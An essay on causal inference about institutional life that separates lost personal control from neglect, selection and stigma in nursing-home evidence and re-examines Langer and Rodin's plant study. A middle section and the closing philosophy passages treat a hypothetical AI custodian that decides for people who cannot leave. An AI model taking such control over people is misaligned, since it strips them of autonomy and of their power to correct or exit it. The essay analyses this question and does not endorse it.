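# Separating lost autonomy from neglect, stigma and poor care in evidence from institutions

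## What an institution changes besides personal control

People in nursing homes, psychiatric wards, prisons and orphanages are often lonelier, more depressed or in poorer health than people outside. One explanation is that they have lost control over their lives, since someone else decides when they eat and sleep and whether they may go out. But an institution also changes many other things, and the people who enter one usually had troubles before they arrived. Working out how much of the harm comes from lost control is a problem of causal inference, the part of statistics that separates causes from mere association. The answer bears on how people would fare under any custodian, meaning anyone who keeps them safe and supplied while holding the power to decide for them.

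### A move into a nursing home

In *Experiences of members of the care triad on transitioning from home*, Skudlik, Lüftl and colleagues (2025) interviewed residents, relatives and care staff in Germany about older people moving into nursing homes when they could no longer manage at home. One resident had no family to go out with him, and the home would not let him out alone for fear of an accident. The manager told him that if he went out by himself, the home would have to cancel his contract. Another resident compared giving up his belongings to his own death, and complained that the home had taken every activity away from him. A wife had to keep reminding staff to give her husband something to drink, because he had so often ended up in hospital with dehydration. This small set of interviews includes lost control, lost possessions, idleness and neglect. If any of these people scored low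 on a wellbeing questionnaire, the score alone would not show which of the four was responsible.

Residents mostly lose small choices. *Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care* (Moilanen, Kangasniemi and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 46 studies in which residents talked about food, sleep, washing, clothes, going outdoors, visitors, spending money and decorating their own rooms. In *Dignity of Older Adults in Long-Term Care Facilities*, residents described bathing and toileting at fixed times, regardless of what they wanted. American residents have a legal right to choose their schedules, including when they sleep and wake, under the federal rule in *Appendix PP State Operations Manual* (2023), the guidance that inspectors use. But a resident who needs help getting to bed can stay up late only if someone is on shift to help her.

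Staffing also belongs on this list. Moilanen and colleagues found that where homes were short of staff, residents went to bed earlier, waited for help to the toilet and got outside less. In *The Impact of Living in a Care Home on the Health*, a resident with a spinal cord injury asked every day when staff would get him up, and was sometimes told that there were too few of them to do it. A man stuck in bed for that reason has both lost control and received poor care. Anyone who attributes his low spirits to only one of these has to show how they ruled out the other.

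Residents also seem to have little company or activity. Observers in *Social interactions and quality of life of residents in aged care facilities* followed 39 residents for 312 hours and found them alone 47.9 percent of the time and outdoors 4.4 percent. In *Everyday life and boredom of people living with dementia*, residents spent 47.5 percent of the observed time doing nothing. These figures need to be compared with figures for similar people living at home, though, since a frail widow in her own flat may also spend half the day alone in a chair.

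Residents can also lose privacy. Some new residents in *Challenges and care strategies associated with the admission to nursing homes*, a review of German research, could not lock their rooms, and other people could walk in at any time. *Being a Nursing Home Resident* lists the change in social standing among the changes new residents find stressful. Residents also lose their old home, often with the friendships and family ties around it, a loss that recurs across the interview studies in *Views on Everyday Life and Reflections on Future Death and Dying*. Of 19 very old people who moved into care homes in *The experience of transitions in care in very old age*, 17 regretted losing familiar objects; one woman missed her kitchen weights.

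Finally, institutional care can change a resident's finances. Skudlik and colleagues note that German care insurance often leaves part of the bill to the resident's own funds or to social assistance. In the studies that Moilanen and colleagues reviewed, better-off residents reported more choice, so a resident who uses up their savings may also lose some control.

### Who enters, and in what state

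People don't enter nursing homes at random, which makes these effects harder to separate. *Predicting nursing home admission in the U.S* (Gaugler, Duval and colleagues, 2007) pooled American studies that followed older people living in the community and recorded who later entered a nursing home. Needing help with three or more basic activities, such as washing or dressing, multiplied the odds of admission (the chance of being admitted divided by the chance of not being admitted) by 3.25. For someone who starts with a 10 percent chance of admission, that means a chance of about 27 percent. Cognitive impairment multiplied the odds by 2.54. An income under $5,000 a year, in 1982 dollars, raised them by 45 percent compared with an income of $5,000 to $10,000.

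*Predictors of nursing home admission in the older population in Belgium* reports similar risk factors among 1,930 people aged 65 and over. Falls, incontinence, Alzheimer's disease, depression, living alone and little education were all associated with a higher risk of admission. If depressed people are more likely to enter a nursing home, its residents will have a higher rate of depression than the surrounding community even if living there harms nobody. Many people also enter straight after a crisis. In *The experience of transitions in care in very old age*, injurious falls, hospital stays or the loss of a carer typically triggered the moves, and all 19 people who went into care homes had some cognitive impairment.

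Statisticians call this selection, and it biases the most natural comparison, between residents and people outside. *Living arrangements, health outcomes, and the buffering role of social capital* presents residents' lower quality of life as evidence that nursing homes damage health, but the gap could have existed when they moved in. People who enter other institutions usually had problems beforehand too, though the routes of entry differ. Courts send people to prison, acute illness brings them to psychiatric wards, and poverty or a parent's death brings children to orphanages.

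Bom, Bakx and Rellstab (2022), in *Well‐being right before and after a permanent nursing home admission*, used a better comparison group, people who were about to enter a nursing home themselves. Their sample was 2,255 Dutch survey respondents aged 75 and over, some surveyed in the year before admission and others up to 18 months after it. The researchers weighted the groups to match on health, care use, income and family situation before entry. The people about to enter were already lonely, at moderate risk of anxiety or depression, and on average past the survey's threshold for inadequate control over their lives. All of this got worse in the first six months after admission. Loneliness rose by 1.1 points on a scale that runs to 11, and inadequate control rose by 1.5 points on its own scale. The estimates then returned to roughly their pre-admission levels, although the raw scores for control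 did not fully recover.

This evidence has limits. The sample leaves out everyone who died within a year of admission, about 30 percent of entrants, and each person answered the survey only once. Dutch nursing homes are also mostly publicly funded and probably vary less in quality than homes elsewhere. Still, the pattern before admission is hard to reconcile with the idea that people lose control only when they enter a nursing home. Illness and dependence seem to take away much of it while they still live at home. Moilanen and colleagues list surveys by Boyle in which residents of institutions reported more choice than people who received care in their own homes.

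The Dutch estimate also combines the effects of everything an institution changes. A resident who loses the right to go out alone but gains regular meals and a nurse at night may have the same score as before. A net change near zero is therefore compatible with harm from lost control and an offsetting benefit from care.

Other evidence on moving into an institution is thinner. Verspeek, Haas and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in cognitive functioning and quality of life after relocation*, followed 47 new residents in Geneva and found that loneliness rose between the first and third month, while depressive symptoms and sense of purpose did not change. They first interviewed residents about two weeks after the move, so they have no measurements from before it. Young, Hall and colleagues (2017), in *Home or foster home care versus institutional long-term care*, a review for the medical evidence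 network Cochrane, concluded that they had too little good data to favour any model of care.

### What the terms mean and how researchers measure them

Control is a person's actual power to decide or change what happens to them, including the power to leave. Researchers observe it by noting house rules, locked doors and who sets the bedtime, or create it by giving some residents choices that others don't get. Perceived control is how much control people believe they have, and it is measured by questionnaire. On the scale that Bom and colleagues used, a score above 22 counts as inadequate control. Actual and perceived control can differ. For example, a depressed resident may report less control than her neighbour under the same rules.

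Autonomy means living by one's own decisions and reasons. Psychologists measure it as the feeling of acting by one's own choice, so a woman who gladly leaves her affairs to her daughter can score high on autonomy while having little control. The measures can be broad. Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences*, counted feeling respected, capable and close to others among the experiences of autonomy. Kind, attentive staff could strengthen all three feelings without letting residents make any more decisions. The paper uses "control" for the experience of others pressuring residents or ignoring their wishes, which is nearly the reverse of its meaning here.

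Neglect is a failure to meet needs for food, treatment, safety, stimulation or company. Researchers identify it from signs such as dehydration, weight loss and pressure sores, from inspections, and from what residents and relatives report. Care quality ranges from neglect to skilled, attentive care, and researchers usually measure it with staffing hours, inspection results and health records. Deaths and hospital stays are less reliable measures because they depend heavily on how ill the residents were when they arrived.

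Stigma is the lower standing and worse treatment that come from being labeled a patient, prisoner or ward. Researchers measure it by asking labeled people how others treat them, or through experiments in which participants judge the same description of a person with and without the label.

### Reading the numbers

Bradshaw and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.33 between residents' autonomy and their wellbeing, and of −0.16 between being controlled and wellbeing. A correlation measures how closely two things rise and fall together, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Squaring it gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is about 11 percent for autonomy and wellbeing and under 3 percent for being controlled and wellbeing.

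Each figure has a 95 percent confidence interval, which for autonomy runs from 0.27 to 0.39. If the research were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. A narrow interval means that chance differences in who took part probably didn't change the result much, but a confounder could still have distorted it.

A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and can create a link between them even when neither affects the other. Short staffing is a likely confounder because it takes away residents' choices and also leaves them thirsty. Residents with more choice would therefore tend to feel better even if choice itself did nothing for them.

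A mediator is a step on the path from a cause to its outcome. In *Determinants of physical, psychological, and social well-being in older adults*, a Pakistani survey, residents with less say in their move had lower physical and psychological wellbeing. The researchers suggest loneliness as the mediator but leave testing this to later studies. Loneliness could be a mediator that follows from the loss of choice, or a confounder that comes with a badly run home where choice is also scarce. The difference matters because researchers want to compare residents who are alike on the confounders, but making them alike on a mediator removes part of the effect they want to measure.

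Randomised trials assign treatment at random, so the groups differ only by chance before it begins. Bradshaw and colleagues found two trials that gave nursing home residents more experience of autonomy. One reported less anxiety and the other more physical activity, but the trials were too few and too different to pool. An ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve a trial that randomly chose which people lose the right to leave.

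That is why natural experiments matter, in which an outside factor determines which residents live in which conditions. *Health Impacts of Nursing Home Staffing* uses an Illinois reform aimed mainly at homes with many patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It compares the change in residents' health in those homes with the change in Illinois homes that had fewer Medicaid patients, and in high-Medicaid homes in other states. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* covers two studies that instead used distance, because people who live near a nonprofit home are more likely to end up in one. Distance can substitute for random assignment only if it has no other connection with residents' health, which needs checking because rural people live farther from most things. Neither example isolates the effect of personal control,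 since a reform that brings in more staff may both improve care and let residents choose when to get up.

### An AI as custodian

All this evidence has to be applied to a case nobody has lived through. In that case, an AI keeps people safe, provides food, housing, treatment and company competently and attentively, and makes their decisions for them. They have no say in the arrangement and cannot leave it.

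Institutions are the obvious place to look for evidence because many people there already depend on a custodian for nearly everything, and researchers have measured how they feel and how long they live. *Carrying on life at home or moving to a nursing home* may offer the nearest human parallel. In that study, frail older people on temporary nursing home stays felt safer with more people and professional help around them, but fixed routines and fewer chances to go outdoors made them feel alienated. They accepted these stays as necessary and feared a permanent one.

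Even setting aside differences between human and AI custodians, evidence from institutions may overstate the harm an AI custodian would do. Nursing home residents lost their homes, friends and social standing along with control, often while in bad health and sometimes without enough to drink. An attentive AI might spare people much of that. But the evidence may also understate the harm, because residents usually keep some control through relatives who complain, inspectors, legal rights and, for a few, the option of moving out. Many also had little control left when they arrived, and the benefit of nursing they badly needed can hide the harm of losing control in average outcomes. A healthy forty-year-old would have far more control to lose, less to gain from the care, and decades to live under an AI custodian.

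## Stating which effect of lost control is wanted

The measured harm of losing control depends on what else changes at the same time. A move into a nursing home changes much more than control. If a resident lost only her control, staff might then look after her less well because she could no longer do much about it, or her care might stay as good as it was. A researcher has to choose which of these comparisons to make before deciding which data to collect.

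### Total and direct effects

In the diagram below, an arrow means that one thing can change another.

```
institution --> lost control -----------------> wellbeing
    |                |                            ^   ^
    |                v                            |   |
    +---------> poor care ------------------------+   |
    |                                                 |
    +---------> stigma, lost home and company --------+
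```

Illness before entry affects almost every variable in the diagram. It is left out only to keep the diagram readable, and any analysis of real data has to account for it.

To define the effects, statisticians distinguish two averages of wellbeing, Y. E[Y | no control] is the average among people who happen to have no control. E[Y | do(no control)] is the average that would result if someone took control away from everybody in the population. The two differ if, for instance, the people who lose control were already depressed.

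The total effect of an institution compares everyone living at home with everyone living in the institution:

E[Y | do(home)] − E[Y | do(institution)]

It covers every path in the diagram, including any benefit from nursing. It also depends on which institutions people enter. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* illustrates this with an imagined study in which cycling has a large effect because most rides are over hills. A programme that sent people cycling on flat ground would not get the same result. Nursing homes also vary, so an average effect from one country's homes may not hold for a different mix of homes.

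The total effect of losing control changes only control, and lets everything that follows from it happen:

E[Y | do(control)] − E[Y | do(no control)]

If people who lose control then get worse care, this effect includes the harm from the worse care. The direct effect of control leaves that harm out by setting care at some level q for everyone:

E[Y | do(control, care = q)] − E[Y | do(no control, care = q)]

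This is how many points of wellbeing people would lose if they lost control but their care stayed the same. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls it a controlled direct effect, and there is one for each level of care.

Pearl also explains why someone might prefer a direct effect to a total one. Suppose a birth-control pill may cause blood clots. Pregnancy causes clots too, and the pill prevents pregnancies, so its total effect depends on how many of the women taking it would otherwise have become pregnant. Its direct effect on the body doesn't depend on that, so researchers can more safely apply an estimate of it to women in another country. The effect of lost control may be harder to apply elsewhere, because even the direct effect can vary with the quality of care.

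### An invented example

This example uses invented scores on a wellbeing scale from 0 to 100. For simplicity, everyone in the same cell has the same score, and nothing else differs between the groups.

| | Good care | Poor care | Points lost to poor care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| No control | 68 | 40 | 28 |
| Points lost with control | 7 | 20 | |

Someone who compared neglected people in an institution with well-supported people outside would find a gap of 35 points. If they attributed all of it to lost control, their estimate would be five times the direct effect under good care, which is 75 − 68 = 7 points. Under poor care, the direct effect is 60 − 40 = 20 points.

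The difference between 20 and 7 is an interaction of 13 points. Poor care does more damage to people without control, perhaps because people who are free to go out can buy lunch if they aren't given any. The 35 points therefore consist of 7 from lost control alone, 15 from poor care alone and 13 that appear only when both are present. Assigning those 13 points to either cause would be arbitrary.

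So far, nothing in the example determines who gets poor care. Now let it reach 80 percent of the people without control and 20 percent of the free, and let lost control be the reason for the difference. The averages are then:

Free: 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 60 = 72

No control: 0.2 × 68 + 0.8 × 40 = 45.6

The total effect of losing control is a loss of 72 − 45.6 = 26.4 points. The direct effect is the loss if control were taken away but the share of people getting poor care stayed at 20 percent, as it is among people with control. That loss is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 20 = 9.6 points. When the share getting poor care rises from 20 to 80 percent, people without control lose another 0.6 × 28 = 16.8 points, which is the indirect effect, through neglect.

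The 9.6 points are what Pearl calls a natural direct effect, because care follows the pattern it would naturally have had if people had kept control. The do-notation above can't generally express this effect. The effect's definition requires each person to live without control while receiving the care they would have received with control, and nobody can observe one person in both conditions at once. The averages are enough here only because the example has no hidden differences between people. In real data, researchers have to assume something similar.

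The total can also be validly divided a second way, which *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) sets out in general form. If care worsens first, while people are still free, the loss through neglect is 0.6 × 15 = 9.0 points. Taking control away afterwards loses another 17.4 points. The total is still 26.4 points, but most of it is now direct.

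The two answers disagree about 7.8 points, which Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, would count separately. Their method splits the total into four parts:

- 7.0 points from lost control under good care
- 2.6 points because lost control hurts more under poor care, and some people would have had poor care anyway
- 7.8 points because lost control both brings extra neglect and makes that neglect more harmful
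- 9.0 points from the extra neglect, at the rate at which neglect harms free people

They compare the 7.8 points to acid reflux, which damages the gullet. In their simplified account, that damage leads to cancer only while the reflux continues. Radiation, by contrast, can permanently damage the reproductive organs, and infertility may follow long after the exposure ends. In the invented example, giving people back their control while the neglect continued would remove the 7.8 points but leave the 9.0.

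*Average Controlled and Average Natural Micro Direct Effects in Summary Causal Graphs* (2024) warns that subtracting the direct effect under good care from the total effect usually doesn't give the harm done through neglect. Here, the difference is 26.4 − 7 = 19.4 points, which includes 2.6 points that people would lose even if powerlessness never made anyone's care worse.

### Neglect as a consequence of powerlessness

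Lost control could lead to poor care by making it harder for people to leave or complain. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people can respond to a failing organisation by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining and pressing for change, which he called voice. A restaurant owner who serves bad food finds out from empty tables or angry customers. A person in custody may be unable to leave and afraid to complain, so staff may not find out that care is poor or feel pressure to improve it.

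Good care takes money and effort, so it tends to get worse unless someone notices and can do something about it. The people receiving it are often the first to notice. If they can neither leave nor safely complain, the custodian has less reason to correct bad care, and it lasts longer. On this argument, neglect is partly a result of powerlessness, and the 16.8 points in the example count as part of the harm of losing control.

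Some evidence from nursing homes fits this argument. *They Make You Pay* (2023), by the American advocacy group Long Term Care Community Coalition, examined 100 inspection reports on residents' fear of retaliation. In a Florida home, residents did not file grievances about poor care. One told the inspector that staff punished complaints by delaying care or sabotaging meals, then asked the inspector to come back later because staff were lingering at the door. The project looked for such cases, so it can't show how common they are. Bomhoff and Friele's *Complaints in long-term care facilities for older persons* notes that homes in the Netherlands, where residents have a right to complain, register relatively few complaints. A low count could mean that residents are satisfied, that they settle things informally, or that they think complaining is pointless or risky.

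Residents, or the relatives acting for them, do seem to leave homes with poor care when they can. Hirth, Banaszak-Holl and colleagues (2003), in *Does Quality Influence Consumer Choice of Nursing Homes?*, analysed residents' assessment records and found that several signs of poor care made a transfer to another home more likely. This doesn't show that homes improve in order to keep residents.

Hirschman's original comparison also needs adjusting for people this dependent. In a later essay, *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, he recalled treating exit as generally no burden, except where people felt loyal, and voice as taking time, effort and perhaps money. A frail resident faces a heavy burden either way. Leaving requires a free bed elsewhere and someone to arrange the move, while complaining may annoy the person who helps her to the toilet.

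Giving only a few people the option to leave could make things worse for the rest. In a passage that Washington Monthly quotes, Hirschman suggested that a lazy monopoly may want to let its most troublesome critics leave. If the residents with the most determined families move out, those who remain lose the people who complained most effectively.

Neglect and powerlessness can also occur together because staff shortages cause both, or because severe illness takes away a person's ability to decide and makes them harder to care for. Relatives, inspectors or conscientious nurses may also keep care good for people who can't demand it. To estimate how much lost control contributes to neglect, researchers would need to see whether care changes when residents gain or lose a safe way to complain or leave, while staffing and illness stay the same. The interviews and transfer records make the mechanism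 plausible, but they don't provide that comparison, so they can't be used to estimate the size of the effect.

### When to subtract neglect

Whether to remove the harm of neglect from an estimate depends on the decision the estimate is meant to inform. Pearl gives the example of a drug that causes headaches in some patients. They take aspirin for relief, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. A doctor judging the benefit to patients who use aspirin as they please needs the drug's total effect. A doctor deciding whether to encourage aspirin needs the drug's direct effects with and without aspirin. A manufacturer hoping to remove the headaches needs the natural direct effect, since patients would still take aspirin for other reasons.

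Likewise, in the invented example, a government that plans to take control away from people and leave everything else to custodians as they are should expect a loss of 26.4 points. If it could somehow guarantee everyone good care, whether or not they are free, the loss would be 7 points. If it could only stop powerlessness from making care worse, leaving the ordinary level of poor care in place, the loss would be 9.6 points.

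Subtracting the effect of neglect is right when something other than lost control causes the neglect, such as a budget cut that worsens care and also restricts residents' choices. It is also right for a custodian whose care would stay good even if nobody could object to it, which may or may not be true of an AI. But when people are neglected because they have lost control, subtracting the neglect can hide the main danger. A report that losing control lowers scores by only 7 points would be correct about people who receive good care, but badly misleading about what happens when people can no longer insist on it.

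The usual statistical adjustment can make this even less clear. If half the people in the example are free, a simple regression that adjusts for care but ignores the interaction gives an effect of 13.5 points, the average of 7 and 20, which is not the direct effect at either level of care. Researchers should estimate the effect separately for well-run and badly run institutions, or at least check whether it differs.

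Researchers can only observe the effect of lost control apart from that of poor care if some residents experience one without the other. Pitts, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery*, studied two exposures that always occurred together. An earlier study had found a 31 percent higher risk of behavioural disorders in children whose mothers had their appendix or gallbladder removed during pregnancy. Every mother who had the surgery also had anaesthetic, so either could be responsible. To estimate the effect of the anaesthetic alone, they assumed that surgery harms the child only through certain recorded events, such as infection or premature birth, and that the anaesthetic affects none of these events. They describe these assumptions as strong and don't claim to have fully solved the problem.

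The same method would be even harder to justify in a nursing home. Researchers would have to assume that poor care harms residents only through recorded events such as dehydration or pressure sores, although it can also leave them bored and lonely. They would also have to assume that lost control causes none of those events, although a resident who can't get her own water may well become dehydrated. But institutions vary more than operations do. Some give good care and little choice, so researchers can look for people in each cell of the table instead of inferring the outcomes for an empty one.

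Robins and colleagues suggest dividing the treatment itself into parts instead. Pitts and colleagues explain the idea with Pearl's imagined nicotine-free cigarette, which would let researchers separate the effect of nicotine from that of everything else in smoke without having to control a smoker's blood pressure. A comparable arrangement for lost control might be an outside advocate who monitors residents' care and can force improvements, while residents still decide nothing. If wellbeing recovered, neglect was probably causing much of the harm. The comparison would fail if residents could direct the advocate, because they would then have regained some control.

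### Kinds and amounts of lost control

In the example, people either have control or lack it, but most people lose only some of it, and the kinds of loss differ a good deal.

| Kind of control | How someone might lose it | What they might keep |
|---|---|---|
| Daily choices | Staff set bedtimes and meals | The option of moving out |
| Treatment | Doctors medicate a patient against her wishes | Her home and daily routine |
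| Residence | Relatives or officials choose where she lives | Choices inside the home |
| Legal status | A court gives a guardian power over her money and contracts | Friends, clothes and hobbies |
| Exit | Staff lock the doors, or she has nowhere else to go | Nearly every choice inside |
| Collective decisions | Managers set rules and budgets without residents | Her private affairs |

These losses can occur separately, and a result for one needn't hold for another. Trials of compulsory outpatient treatment, for example, test a fairly small loss, since most patients keep their homes and decide how to spend their days. The losses probably differ in how much neglect they cause. Someone who can't choose her dinner can still complain about her care, but someone who can't leave, has no legal standing and has no say in the rules depends much more on the custodian's goodwill. A trial that lets residents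 choose their bedtime changes none of those three conditions, so it can't measure the neglect that would follow from losing the power to leave.

The amount of control also depends on what people can actually do. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) defines freedom as all the ways of living that a person could reach given their resources, their abilities and the conditions of their society. A two-storey house is safe shelter for someone with strong legs but becomes less safe as their legs weaken. Similarly, a resident in a wheelchair whom nobody will push has the right to go out but cannot. Counting choices can also mislead, because one unlocked door gives a resident more control than a menu with ten puddings.

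How long the loss lasts also matters. A woman who hands her affairs to her daughter and can take them back next week has kept some control that a woman under permanent guardianship has lost. Researchers also can't assume that harm rises in proportion to the control lost. Losing the last remaining choice might do more harm than losing all the earlier ones, or people might mind little once they have got used to deciding nothing. Researchers can't tell which is true by studying small losses in mostly free lives.

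### Which outcome to measure

The answer may also depend on which outcome is measured. Reported wellbeing is closest to what most people mean by a life going well, and it can show a loss that has no medical signs. But residents who fear their staff may give cheerful answers, and residents who have stopped expecting much may rate a poor life as satisfactory. Both would make the harm of lost control look smaller than it is. Interviewers from outside the institution can reduce the fear, but probably not the effect of lowered expectations.

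Researchers can compare symptoms such as depression or anxiety between residents and people living elsewhere by using the same questionnaire in each place. Diagnoses are riskier to compare because someone has to examine the person. A home that neglects its residents may diagnose fewer of them, which makes them appear healthier. Symptom scales miss people who aren't ill but dislike how they have to live.

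Function means being able to walk, wash, dress and manage ordinary tasks. It can decline even when staff are kind, if they do everything for residents who could still do it themselves. That decline would be a harm caused by lost control, and it might not show up in a satisfaction survey for months. Many residents also lose function to disease, so a study needs a comparison group with a similar decline from disease.

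Death is the hardest outcome to misreport, but it captures only part of what matters. A custodian who locks every door may prevent fatal accidents but make residents miserable, and would look successful in a study of mortality. Deaths can also distort measures of wellbeing, because if the residents in the worst condition die early, the average among survivors can rise without anybody feeling better. Researchers should therefore report deaths alongside wellbeing, and state their main outcome before looking at the results.

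### Whether welfare is enough

In the invented example, people with no control and good care score 68, while free people with poor care score 60. Someone who judges only by that scale would prefer custody with good care to freedom with poor care. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, rejects such trades. He imagines an AI much smarter than humans that acts in their best interests, but still calls lost autonomy "a harm for which no reward can adequately compensate".

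Krook's main argument draws on American slavery. Slave owners defended it by saying slaves were happy and had food and shelter. He answers that captives can't be truly happy, and cites Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy.

This argument includes a claim about measurement, that captives can look happy when they aren't. Welfarists, who hold that only how well people's lives go for them ultimately matters, can agree. If a slave is miserable while he sings, slavery has lowered his welfare and the observers measured it badly. To disagree with welfarists, Krook must also claim that lost autonomy would be a grave wrong even if the happiness were real. Douglass's remark doesn't support that further claim.

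The slavery comparison has the same problem as evidence from institutions. Enslaved people suffered violence, forced labour and separation from their families along with their loss of freedom, so the horror of slavery doesn't show how bad lost freedom would be on its own. Krook could reply that a slave with a kind master is still wronged, because he lives under someone else's arbitrary power. A welfarist may attribute this wrong to the risk that the master turns cruel. They would reach different conclusions only if the master were certain to remain kind, in which case Krook would still object and the welfarist would ask who is worse off, and in what way.

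Welfarists can also challenge Krook's claim that nothing can compensate for lost autonomy. If he is right, it seems wrong to quarantine a traveller for a week even to save many lives, and few people believe that. Krook compares rule by AI to conservatorship, in which a guardian takes over for someone who can't decide in their own interests. He could say that such a person has little autonomy left to lose, but this isn't true of the traveller. A more defensible version of his view would give autonomy great weight in its own right but let very large benefits sometimes outweigh it.

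Part of the disagreement is about what welfare is. If welfare is pleasant experience, a contented person is no worse off without control. If welfare is getting what one wants, a woman who wants to run her own life is worse off without control even if her days are pleasant, and a mood questionnaire would not measure that loss.

London and Heidari object to measuring wellbeing on a single scale, because this assumes that every part of a life fits on that scale and that trading one part for another is never wrong in itself. They argue that people have a claim to a basic minimum in each of several areas of life, and that beyond this people should be able to pursue their own plans. If control over one's life is among those areas, the extra 8 points in the example couldn't justify custody that pushed people below the minimum. It is hard to decide where the minimum lies, and what to do when a person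 can have either adequate care or adequate control but not both.

Researchers don't have to resolve this before publishing. They can report how much control people had alongside their wellbeing score, without including it in the score. A reader who sees "68, unable to leave" beside "60, free to leave" can then apply either view.

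## Checking the small early experiments on control

The direct effect of control is hard to see in ordinary institutions because choice and care tend to get better or worse together. In an experiment, researchers can try to change one and keep the other the same. The best-known attempt took place in 1973 in a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut. Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, suspected that residents were in poor condition partly because they had almost nothing to decide, and that giving them decisions would therefore help.

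### Two floors in Connecticut

The two psychologists picked two floors of the home whose residents seemed similar and randomly assigned each floor one of two messages. The home's administrator delivered the messages at a meeting in each floor's lounge. She stressed the residents' responsibility for themselves on the fourth floor and the staff's responsibility for them on the second.

Besides hearing the talk, fourth-floor residents could make certain choices and had a plant to look after. On the second floor, staff made the decisions and watered the plants. The choices were small. *Mindfulness*, Harvard Magazine's 2010 profile of Langer, mentions where to meet guests and which activities to do, and SUE, a company that teaches behavioural design, adds when to go to a film night.

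According to *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* in the World Database of Happiness, residents rated their own happiness from 1 to 8, one week before the meetings and three weeks after them. Staff also observed and rated the residents.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth floor (own responsibility) | 6.31 | 6.65 | +0.34 |
| Second floor (staff responsibility) | 5.99 | 5.84 | −0.15 |

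The two changes differed by 0.49 points, which was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Langer and Rodin also reported significant improvements in alertness and active participation.

Only 45 of the 91 residents on the two floors took part in these measurements. The results therefore cover only residents who were able and willing to answer, and probably leave out many of the frailest. With so few people, one resident's answer can affect the average. If the 45 were split about evenly between the floors, a single resident who moved from 4 to 8 on the scale would raise her floor's average by about 0.18 points.

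The staff ratings have a different weakness. Stuart McKelvie, a psychologist at Bishop's University in Quebec whose email Tollefsrud (2014) quotes, reread both papers and noted in their favour that the raters did not know which treatment the residents had received. That helps, although staff may notice that residents on their ward have started watering plants. Blinding also doesn't correct for some nurses rating more generously than others. If each floor's own nurses rated its residents, a generous nurse upstairs could produce some of the gap.

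The study also had no comparison group that heard neither message. The second floor's happiness fell slightly, so some of the difference between the floors could come from a talk that discouraged residents by telling them staff would take care of everything. That effect would still be interesting, but it wouldn't show that choice makes people happier.

### Counting the deaths

Rodin and Langer published an 18-month follow-up in 1977. Nurses' ratings still favoured the fourth floor, and fewer of its residents had died, the result that made the study famous. According to Green (2014), who looked up the original figures, 7 of 47 residents (15 percent) had died on the fourth floor and 13 of 44 (30 percent) on the second.

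To judge whether chance could explain the gap, Rodin and Langer calculated a z-score, which divides a difference by its standard error, the amount such differences typically vary by chance. Researchers usually call a result significant if z is above 1.96. Rodin and Langer reported 3.14. If the treatment did nothing, a score that far from zero would occur in about one in 600 studies.

That figure was wrong. A year later they published a correction that lowered it, called the result "only marginally significant" and advised more caution about the deaths. Green gives the corrected figure as 1.74, while Hall quotes it as 1.73 in *Hotels and houseplants*, in the magazine The Skeptic.

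Anyone can check this from the counts. Across both floors, 20 of 91 residents died, or 22.0 percent. If the treatment made no difference, the standard error of the gap would be:

√(0.220 × 0.780 × (1/47 + 1/44)) = 0.0869

The z-score is then:

z = (0.2955 − 0.1489) / 0.0869 = 1.69

A gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 9 times in 100. Green found it odd that the original calculation first transformed the proportions with an arcsine function when a simpler test was available. But the transformation gives a z of about 1.70, so the choice of method can't explain the original 3.14.

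The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in death rates runs from 2 percentage points higher on the fourth floor to 32 points lower. Three deaths could have removed almost the whole gap, because 10 deaths on each floor would have made the rates 21 and 23 percent.

Even without any mistakes, a study this small can also exaggerate an effect. With 91 residents and this death rate, a difference has to reach about 17 percentage points to be statistically significant. If giving residents more choice really prevented 5 deaths per 100 people, which would be a very large benefit for an intervention as small as a plant and a film night, any significant result would exaggerate it more than threefold. Journals and newspapers prefer significant results, so the small studies that people remember tend to be the ones that overestimated most.

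The correction has attracted far less attention than the finding. The clinical psychologist James Coyne counted 848 citations for the study and six for the correction, according to McKnight's, an American trade publication on long-term care. More than 30 years after the correction, Harvard Magazine still reported that the plants and choices had helped residents live longer.

### One floor for each message

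Langer and Rodin assigned the two talks by floor, so everyone on the fourth floor heard one and everyone on the second floor heard the other. This kept neighbours from comparing what they had been told, but it also meant that any other difference between the floors could affect the death counts, which no recalculation can correct. Hall suggests that fitter residents may have lived higher up, or that one floor had more sunshine or more diligent staff.

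The observed difference between the floors, D, is the sum of two quantities:

D = effect of the message + difference the floors would have had anyway

The experiment doesn't show how much of D came from what residents were told and how much from other differences between the floors. Putting 500 residents on each floor would measure D more precisely but wouldn't separate the two. Choosing the floor at random doesn't separate them either, because there were only two possible draws. If the fourth floor was going to have fewer deaths regardless of what its residents were told, it still had a one in two chance of getting the message about responsibility.

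Langer and Rodin chose floors with similar residents, which makes a large difference at the start less likely. The happiness scores still started 0.32 points apart, but comparing changes rather than final scores removes a constant gap like this. The comparison of deaths can't be corrected in the same way because there is no starting score to subtract. The floors could also have become different over the 18 months, after the researchers had checked that they were alike, if a good nurse left one floor or an infection spread on it.

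Statisticians can at least allow for the fact that residents on one floor tend to resemble each other. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between floors rather than between residents on the same floor. It determines the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of residents on a floor. With m = 45 and an assumed ICC of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 44 × 0.02 = 1.88. The 91 residents then carry only as much information as 48 independent people would. The z-score shrinks by the square root of the design effect:

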